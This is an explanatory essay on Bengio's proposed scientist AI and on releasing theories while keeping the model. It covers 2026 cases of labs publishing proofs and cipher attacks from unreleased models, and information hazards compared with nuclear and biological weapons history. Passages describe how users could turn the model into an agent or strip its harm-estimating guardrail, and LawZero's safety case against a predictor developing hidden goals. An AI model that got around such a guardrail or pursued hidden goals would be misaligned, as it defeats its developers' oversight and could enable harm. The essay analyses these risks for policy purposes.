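# Publishing Theories Discovered by a Scientist AI While Withholding the Model

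## What is a scientist AI, and what does it mean to publish its theories but keep the model?

A scientist AI is a kind of AI that explains data and estimates probabilities but is not trained to pursue goals in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own. They expect a scientist AI to speed up research, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help people find out whether far more powerful AI can be safe.

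A laboratory with a working scientist AI would own both the model and a growing stock of theories produced by it. The model is the software and its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. The theories are explicit statements of causes and effects, in words or mathematics, that a person can read and use without the model. The laboratory could therefore publish the theories in a journal and keep the model to itself or to a few selected users.

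Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could have the model design biological weapons or tailor propaganda. They add that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. They want security measures around the system, as well as laws and treaties, because they do not think technical safeguards alone can manage these risks. Access control helps against both kinds of misuse, but it cannot stop people from copying a published theory, combining it with other knowledge and applying it.

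### From data to probabilities

The process starts with observations. Measurements and the outputs of computer programs go in as facts, but most of the available data is text, and people write falsehoods. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the design, which treats most text as a record that somebody said something. For example, if someone wrote that the Earth is flat, the system takes it as a fact that they wrote it, but treats the claim itself as a hypothesis whose probability it has to estimate.

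The part of the system that generates theories to explain these data is the world model. A theory here is a network of statements, each linked to the statements that directly cause it. Many theories can explain the same data, so the world model gives each one a weight, which depends on how well it fits and how briefly one can write it down:

weight of theory T ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

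Fit is the probability of the observed data if the theory were true. The second factor, brevity, halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024. Suppose that theory A takes 100 bits to write and theory B takes 103, but the data are four times as probable under B. Brevity favours A by a factor of eight and fit favours B by a factor of four, so A's weight is twice B's. If these are the only two theories considered, A has a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3.

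A second component, the inference machine, answers particular questions. It does not pick the leading theory and discard the rest. It averages over all of them by weight:

P(answer | question) = sum over theories T of P(answer | question, T) × weight of T

If an experiment has a 10% chance of success under A and a 70% chance under B, the answer is 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 70%, or 30%. Bengio and colleagues want the system to average over theories for safety. When two theories explain the data equally well and an action is harmful under only one of them, the system should report a substantial chance of harm instead of assuming the other theory is true.

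Nobody can list every possible theory, so in practice the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the sum over them. Its developers can train it largely on examples that the world model simulates, so more computing power improves it even without new measurements. It takes in a question and a candidate answer, returns a probability, and keeps no memory between questions. In research, the system would repeatedly propose experiments likely to distinguish between the remaining theories, and people would run them and add the results to the data.

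Much of this is still a plan. When Bengio and colleagues published the proposal, researchers had tried the underlying methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

### Why the theories should be readable

Publishing a theory makes sense only if people can read it. Bengio and colleagues expect that people could read a scientist AI's theories, mostly because of how the system weights them. It gives more weight to short theories. It also favours theories whose predictions take less computation, because it cannot give a theory full credit for predictions that it lacks the computing power to work out. Both criteria favour concise causal mechanisms in words or mathematics, which is how human scientists write their theories. The world model can also break a subject into many small mechanisms with a few variables each, though some of those may contain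 a complicated formula. In principle, a theory could even consist of the parameters of a specialised neural network, which no one could read. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a last resort, since any more compact theory that explained the data equally well would get more weight.

No one has built the system yet, so the claim that its theories will be readable is a prediction. The proposal's main evidence is the precedent of human science, whose theories are readable and still account for a great deal of data. This evidence is only suggestive. A short theory can be hard to read, as a heavily compressed computer program is. What counts as short also depends on the language in which the system writes, which the proposal doesn't specify. Some subjects may have no compact theory at all.

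Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the answers will be as interpretable as the theories. They expect the inference machine will often give answers that are roughly right but hard to interpret in full. In the same way, a physicist may know the equations for flowing water and still judge by intuition where a splash will land, without being able to explain the judgement. A user could press for more and more detailed explanations, but some answers may still be impossible to retrace completely, even if anyone can read the theories.

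### Stating a theory and using it

The game of Go shows how hard it can be to work out the consequences of a simple theory. Its nine rules fit on one page of code. No computer can play perfectly, and playing at the level of the best humans took large neural networks such as AlphaGo, which became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules. Someone who knows only the rules has a complete theory of Go but will lose to any competent amateur.

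Bengio and colleagues find the same pattern in physics. The equations of quantum physics are short, and in principle a modest number of well-chosen experiments could identify them. But using them to calculate exactly how a particular molecule behaves is infeasible, and for large systems the approximations fail too. Scientists therefore use chemical theories, which are less general and less exact but make the calculations feasible. Biological theories serve the same purpose for systems too large for chemistry.

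A theory can be short to write down but take a lot of computation to use, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a theory has 50 yes-or-no variables, such as symptoms, exposures and genes, each with at most two direct causes among the others and no causal loops. Describing how a variable depends on its causes takes one probability for each combination of the causes' values, so at most four. The whole theory fits in a diagram of arrows and at most 200 numbers. Now suppose someone asks how probable a certain exposure is, given a certain symptom. The brute-force method is to add up the probabilities of every combination of values that the other 48 variables could take. Over all 50 variables there are up to 2^50 combinations, about 10^15, and a computer that handled a billion of them per second would need 13 days.

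| Variables | Numbers needed to state the theory (at most) | Combinations in a brute-force sum | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | about 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 400 | about 10^30 | about 40 trillion years |

Algorithms that exploit the sparse arrows are often much faster than brute force, but no known method is fast for every network of this kind. The design therefore needs an inference machine. Its developers do most of the computation once, in training, and each later answer takes little.

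Some questions are easy, however. A reader who already knows the values of both causes of a variable can just look up the right one of the four numbers. Questions are harder when they require reasoning from effect to cause or leave many variables unspecified, and most questions that people ask do one or the other. Readers of a published theory can also use their own tools, such as simulators and other AI models, so the size of the gap depends on the reader.

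It also depends on which theory the laboratory publishes. Something like the quantum equations would leave readers to do nearly all the calculation, while something like chemistry would be longer and less exact but would have much of the calculation already done. Publishing a single theory also leaves out the model's averaging across theories. In the earlier example, readers who received only theory A would estimate the experiment's chance of success at 10%, while the model would estimate it at 30%. To convey that doubt, the laboratory would also have to publish the rival theory and the weights of both.

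### What a developer can release

Besides publishing a theory, a developer can release a single answer or design, let outsiders question the model, or hand over the weights. These options differ in what the recipient gets and how much control the developer keeps.

| Release | What the recipient gets | Can the developer monitor its use? | Can the developer revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A general account of causes and effects, which readers can apply to questions of their own | No | No |
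| Single answer or design | One result, such as a probability or the structure of one compound | No | No |
| Query access | Answers to the recipient's own questions, from a model that stays on the developer's computers | Yes, question by question | Yes for future questions, no for answers already given |
| Weights | The model itself, to run, copy and alter | No | No |

Query access is the only one of the four that leaves the developer with continuing control. The developer can log questions, refuse some of them, limit their number and close accounts. This control is partial, because each answer is itself a release that no one can undo, and a customer can collect many answers.

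Neither a theory nor a design can be recalled once it is published, but a theory is broader in scope. A reviewer looking at the structure of one compound can at least ask what that compound does, whereas a theory of how a whole class of compounds acts in the body also applies to compounds that nobody has made yet.

Releasing the weights gives away the most, because anyone who has them can generate new theories, ask the model anything, and remove its safeguards. The proposal relies on a guardrail, in which the scientist AI estimates the probability that an answer would cause harm and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that someone with bad intentions could remove it. The guardrail can therefore be relied on only while the developer runs the model. It could also screen a theory before publication, but it cannot control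 what readers later do with the theory.

### Hazards from true information

A dangerous theory from a scientist AI would be a problem because it was correct, whereas most safety rules for information concern falsehood, fraud or privacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of risk an "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A scientist AI assigns probabilities to its theories, and a published theory with a probability of 60% may turn out to be wrong. A wrong theory can mislead people or waste effort, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

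Three kinds of hazard in his typology bear directly on publication. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the definitions. A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without detailed specifications. *What are information hazards*, another post on the same forum, gives the example of using a fission reaction. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already known.

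A harmful design would normally be a data hazard, and a harmful theory an idea hazard. A harmful theory that comes with measured constants can be both, since the constants are data. Any of the four releases can create an attention hazard, and so can a refusal to release. For example, a laboratory that announces it has withheld a theory on a named subject tells others which subject to investigate.

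### Where the design stands

LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the scientist AI, bases its safety case for the design on the 2026 paper. In that paper, the neural network that estimates probabilities is called the Predictor and serves as the inference machine. A second network, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that bear on a question, which the system can return with its answer. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by at least a set amount.

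The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of serious harm beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of error, among all the Predictors that training could start from, where error is how far a Predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for what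 happens in the world after it answers.

The inequality follows easily from its premises, so the guarantee depends mainly on C and R, neither of which can be computed directly in practice. The paper calls the 10^−20,000 figure a heuristic, and real errors in a neural network are seldom independent. Tests could refute a claim that R is small but could not by themselves prove it. The guarantee also depends on what the training data reveal, so the guardrail could miss a hazard that does not appear in the data. Many releases could also be acceptable individually but unacceptable together, which the paper leaves to be checked in each deployment.

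LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. According to LawZero, the case addresses the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and does not by itself cover deliberate misuse by people. Such misuse is most of what makes publication difficult. If the safety case succeeds completely, the public can trust that a scientist AI did not slant its theories to serve its own purposes, but an honest theory of how a pathogen spreads would still be available to someone who wanted to spread one.

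No one has yet built a scientist AI at the scale of today's leading models. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero needs more computing power and more engineers to build the system. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary ones. Meanwhile, it plans to adapt existing open-weight models, though doing so would lose the mathematical guarantees. A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. LawZero (2026) reports that Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the work in September 2026, and describes the system as still in development. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* surveys the AI discoveries in the news that autumn, which came from the large laboratories, chiefly from their language models.

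## How have laboratories published findings from models they withheld?

In 2026, two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, repeatedly published findings from models that the public could not use. The models were language models rather than scientist AIs, and most of the findings were mathematical proofs or attacks on ciphers rather than theories of causes and effects. These cases are still the closest working examples of publishing a scientist AI's theories while withholding the model, because outsiders had to judge the results without the systems that produced them.

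### Early proofs from unnamed models

First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems for testing whether AI can write proofs that experts can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten in February, while it was still in training, and published an attempt at each. OpenAI judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct. It had also believed that its attempt at problem 2 was correct, but said publicly that it had changed its mind. For some problems, staff had picked the best of a few attempts, so readers could see which problems the model had failed to solve but not every failed run.

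The next case was a single proof, in which an internal model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+ε) with an ε that shrinks towards zero as n increases. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

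OpenAI published the proof with an abridged record of the model's reasoning, but did not release or name the model. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, which OpenAI says gives a much richer picture than the original solution. The construction used tools from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had connected with the problem, and other mathematicians soon used the idea in their own work. By August OpenAI had listed five papers that followed from it.

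### Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and AES

On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains both attacks and how the company handled them before publication.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer confirm who sent a message. It is a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could attack the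 scheme. That work left open whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently, and Mythos Preview found one.

The discovery reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the small version, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. A computer performing a billion operations per second would have needed about 585 years before the discovery and would need less than five minutes after it. Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to attack. The designers could restore the intended security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

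Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dropped the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

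The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds of the same operation. Cryptographers also study versions with fewer rounds to see how large the margin of safety is, and this attack works on seven. It belongs to a family of attacks that save time by storing intermediate results in a large table. At one stage, the best earlier attack had to try 256 values and look each one up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attack no longer has to try them separately. The fingerprint takes more work to compute, but with some further optimisations the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures running time. It is still only of theoretical interest, because an attacker would need the encrypted versions of 2^105 messages of their own choosing.

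This attack also cost about $100,000. The early runs ended with messages that the existing attacks couldn't be improved, and a researcher had to tell the model several times to look for something new. The model then took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and spent several hundred hours learning the field and writing the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because anyone can run it from start to finish and see whether it recovers the key.

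Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and notified NIST's public mailing list when it published. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives those who can fix a weakness notice before the public hears of it. The company also consulted academics and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It then released both papers in full, with demonstration code for HAWK and a record of the model's reasoning when it found the main AES idea. Full publication carried little risk, because nobody has deployed HAWK, and the AES attack was on a version with fewer than the ten rounds in real use. Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do about an attack that would work on systems in use, and asks academia, government and industry to help decide.

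Anthropic did hold back some later findings. The most striking is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic announced these figures but postponed publishing the details until it had studied the results further, and did the same with an attack on six of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. In Bostrom's terms, this creates a small attention hazard, since other cryptographers now know that far better attacks exist and which ciphers to examine. The full ciphers remain unbroken, so the harm is probably slight, but a similar announcement about a cipher in use could do serious harm.

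### Ten results from unreleased Astra

OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* around the start of August. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems, from high-dimensional sphere packing to quantum complexity. OpenAI's staff used the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI also released the model's account of its thinking for each solution. Outsiders could use a released version, GPT-6 Astra, about a month later, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported.

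Henry Yuen, whose earlier theorem was the starting point for one of the ten results, received a write-up a couple of days before the release. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls making little progress on the same problem a month earlier with GPT-5.5, a public model. He presumed the new proof was correct because of the reported Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. He was pleased that it built on his paper and went beyond the limits of his method.

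According to OpenAI, the computing needed to find the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in total. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who took the figure to be per problem, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Ten successes in ten attempts would be very different evidence about the model from ten in a thousand, but the proofs would be equally good as mathematics, because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct.

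### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that they can, meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed can grow without limit in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quoted the company as calling the internal model that produced the proof "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 agents, copies of the model working in parallel, ran for 88 hours, and that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

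Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. Buckmaster asked OpenAI's employees whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. According to his public statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, they told him the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer his question about training. He added that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says Its AI Just Solved a 90-Year-Old Math Problem* also reports his claim that OpenAI offered him full credit on condition that Alpöge got none.

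OpenAI denies using the unpublished work. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI розв'язала задачу на мільйон і потрапила в гучний науковий скандал*, relaying a Gizmodo report, says that OpenAI ruled out direct access to user data by its developers or agents but could not fully rule out the use of de-identified data from its products. Outsiders cannot tell from the proof alone whether OpenAI used the work, because two groups can reach similar ideas independently and only OpenAI can inspect what the model learned from.

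Neither side disputes that OpenAI began its effort because it heard about Anthropic's. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it began using its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them. This matters to a laboratory that hopes to withhold a theory, because a rumour that a solution existed was enough to make a competitor spend millions of dollars and announce its own within days. The mathematician Terence Tao drew a different lesson, which RBC-Ukraine also reports, that researchers may stop sharing their conjectures if rumours provoke companies into outspending the people who had the idea.

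### 722 manuscripts at once

Before the end of September, OpenAI claimed to have solved over 100 old problems in mathematics with an internal model, but it did not say which ones or when it would publish the solutions. Mathematicians complained that they could not assess claims without proofs. OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent, unpaid one instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group has no power over any company's decisions.

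AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for laboratories that continue to do so, which should publish promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and not turn the results into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

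On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The release also contained Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that the release did not include the prompts or the model's name.

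The statistics partly address Willison's complaint. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so if each family settled one problem, about 9% of attempts led to a publication. This only roughly indicates the model's success rate, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant and some families may cover more than one problem.

Errors came to light almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean offers some protection against such errors, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Some papers were also very hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*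 (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who said the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole release. In a statement reported in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and called the publication of so many papers at once a demonstration of power. OpenAI argues that it must keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. It says it is working to release the model responsibly but gives no date.

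### A proof in the hands of a committee

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three ways OpenAI tried to publish results on 26 October. It posted a result about waves and another in computer science, and asked outside experts to write an explanation of the second. It gave a third result, in physics, to a committee of five physicists who would decide when to publish it. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for any of the results. The experts would get credit for their own explanations and would make sure that the results acknowledged earlier work.

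The physics result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation. Such a proof is part of another Millennium problem. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which dates the written proof to 9 September. Because the work was long and complex, the company postponed the release until the Lean version was finished in mid-October. AGMAI called for immediate publication, but the committee wanted to check the proof first.

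On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean version, which runs to about a million lines. It withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which its members did not claim to understand fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Secrecy was already becoming less useful, because within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code and publishing them, as *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a second post on the same blog, reports. The post also argues that the official statement of the problem excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI had proved.

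On 25 November, the committee released everything it still held, marked as unassessed. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend the delay in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the work it was built on. They still favour a short, fixed delay for such checks, but concluded that the group that applies a policy should not also set it.

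A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean can confirm that a formal argument is valid, but people still have to check that it proves what the paper claims.

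### How far the cases resemble a scientist AI's theories

| Finding | Who saw it before publication | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof | Outside mathematicians, who checked it | Internal at publication |
| HAWK and AES attacks | HAWK's authors (HAWK only), academics, the US government, industry partners | Selected organisations |
| Ten results | At least one author of earlier work | Public about a month later |
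| Yang–Mills proof | Five physicists, who controlled its release | Internal at publication |

In all of these cases, people could check the finding without the model. They could run the HAWK attack on a random key, or have a computer check a proof in Lean. Checking a scientist AI's theory of how a class of compounds acts in the body would require laboratory experiments. Checking was already the slow step for the AES attack, and it would probably be even slower for a causal theory.

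Most of the published results settled one question each, so they are closer to single answers than to general theories, though the distinction is not sharp. The unit-distance proof answered one question about points on a plane, but within weeks other mathematicians had used its method on other problems.

The cases provide less evidence about whether a scientist AI's theories would be readable. The prediction that they would be depends on a design that gives more weight to short theories, and nothing in the laboratories' accounts suggests that their models favoured short proofs. A 1,147-page proof is explicit in that every step is written out, but five eminent physicists could not fully understand it in the time they had.

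These cases are also weak evidence about hazards. The laboratories and the physicists said they delayed to check correctness, length or credit, not because a result was dangerous. The HAWK finding comes closest to dual use, but it was an easy case because the scheme had known authors to warn, a public competition designed to expose its flaws, and no users to harm. A general theory of how pathogens spread might have no single owner to notify and no fallback comparable to a larger key size.

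## Is an explicit theory more hazardous to release than answers from an opaque model?

An explicit theory explains why its answers hold, while an opaque model gives answers without a usable explanation. Whether the theory is more hazardous to release depends on how people would otherwise get the model's answers. Publishing a theory is almost always less hazardous than releasing the model's weights. A theory helps skilled readers more than a single published answer would, but it helps unskilled readers less. It may be only slightly more hazardous at first than monitored access to the model, but the hazard can grow as readers' tools improve, and the laboratory cannot withdraw a published theory.

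### Three different comparisons

Weights are the easiest case to compare with a published theory, because anyone who has them can have the scientist AI generate the theory and then answer questions about it. More people could use a published theory, because running a large model takes expensive computers and reading a paper doesn't. An opaque model might also never produce the theory in a form that people can use. But an attacker who can afford the computers would rarely prefer the paper.

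Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing an insight is most useful to highly capable people who could not quite have reached it themselves, while releasing a model's weights is most useful to people who could not afford to train it.

A single published answer is as hard to withdraw as a theory, but it covers less. Suppose a theory explains what makes a class of compounds toxic, and the answer is the structure of one of them. Someone with the structure knows which compound to make, though they still have to make it, and a government can add that compound to a list of controlled substances. Someone with the theory has to design a compound first, but may arrive at one that is not on any list.

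Monitored access is the hardest to compare with releasing a theory, because users get finished answers while the developer keeps some control. The comparison also depends on whether the model is opaque. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question a scientist AI's explanations, so a hostile user who got past the checks could learn much of a theory along with the answers. Access to a scientist AI would then be more hazardous than access to an opaque model of equal ability, though the hazard would still come only from users who got past the checks.

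### Why a theory could be more dangerous

Readers can apply a published theory to questions that nobody has reviewed. With monitored access to the model, the developer can refuse a question about one pathogen and allow one about another. Once it has published a theory that covers both, it cannot stop readers from using the theory to investigate either.

Understanding also helps people recover from mistakes. Someone told to turn left at a church that is no longer there can still find the house if they have a map. Similarly, when an answer fails, a person who knows why it should have worked can look for the step that went wrong. Without that knowledge, they may not know what to change.

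Readers can also combine a theory with things its publisher never considered. *Knowing Machines*, by MacKenzie, recounts how public knowledge of the hydrogen bomb grew piece by piece. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop an American magazine, The Progressive, from printing a writer's conjectures about the bomb's design. The case failed, drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the conjectures. A student helping the defense then found a technical report that a declassification error had put on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s there was enough public material for an illustrated coffee-table book.

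These problems are worse because the developer has no log of how people use a published theory. A developer that catches someone misusing a monitored model can read the person's past questions to see what they were planning, but it may learn that a published theory was misused only after the harm occurs.

### Why answers could be more dangerous

An opaque model's answers include the inference from theory to result, which is often the part that takes the most work. Nuclear weapons design shows how much work can remain after the theory is settled. The designers whom MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi interviewed at the American laboratories did not doubt the basic physics, and they had some of the fastest computers in the world. Yet one designer said that their simulation programs, which ran to as many as a million lines, left out "major pieces of physics", and a prediction within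 25% of the measured yield counted as pretty good. The designers had to adjust the programs to match the results of real explosions.

A model can also fit its answers to the user's situation, whereas a paper is the same for every reader. Users can describe their equipment and what went wrong, and ask what to try next. This lowers the skill they need, although they still have to ask sensible questions and carry out the advice.

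The two sets of arguments concern different people. Theories are most dangerous to release to the few people who can work out the implications themselves, while answers are most dangerous to release to the many who can't. The size of each group depends on how much of the work requires skills that neither a theory nor an answer provides.

### Evidence from weapons programmes

Researchers call such skills tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge matters so much to bomb design that nuclear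 weapons would be partly "uninvented" if the designers retired without training successors.

By April 1943, the physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, already had the basic idea and most of the nuclear physics. One future Nobel laureate advised a friend not to join, saying the design would be easy once the materials were available. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of the hardest problems had turned out to be in engineering.

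Later programmes could learn from the first one, and some had its design. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for each.

| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Design information from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description and diagram from a spy at Los Alamos |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Manual that former Los Alamos staff helped write from memory |
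| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Fragments that Soviet advisers left behind |

The Soviet case is the most relevant to the choice between theories and answers. Soviet physicists already understood the theory, and the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them something closer to an answer, a particular design that worked. Copying it still took them slightly longer than it had taken the Americans to invent it. The leader of the Soviet design team later said that his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and then spent several years mastering one part of it. An American official reportedly said that even a step-by-step design doesn't guarantee success on the first try.

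The dates make design look harder than it was, however, because every programme in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material. MacKenzie declines to estimate from them how long design alone takes. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a better test of design difficulty because it had access to American nuclear material and to Los Alamos's written data. It opened in 1952, and its tests failed or disappointed until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen unfamiliar designs, so its failures do not show whether it could have copied an old one.

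Some explicit knowledge did save a lot of work. Knowing that a bomb was possible and which materials worked let later programmes skip the alternatives. The Soviet team explored fewer approaches in parallel partly because of an official American account published in 1945. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort helped in the same way.

Although MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, they accept in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis similarly concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early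 on.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that written knowledge often took biological weapons programmes no further than nuclear ones, even though biological weapons need far less industry. She studied the American and Soviet programmes, the smaller South African one and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Success depended on how a programme organised and managed its experts' work, as well as on having the right information and experts. Secret programmes suffered most, because secrecy made it harder for their members to share what they knew.

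*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), on her later book of the same name, relays her point that even laboratory protocols are incomplete. Scientists usually adapt a protocol to their own laboratory and rarely write down the changes, so a newcomer often needs someone to demonstrate it. These gaps would limit a reader of a published theory even more, since a theory normally contains no protocol.

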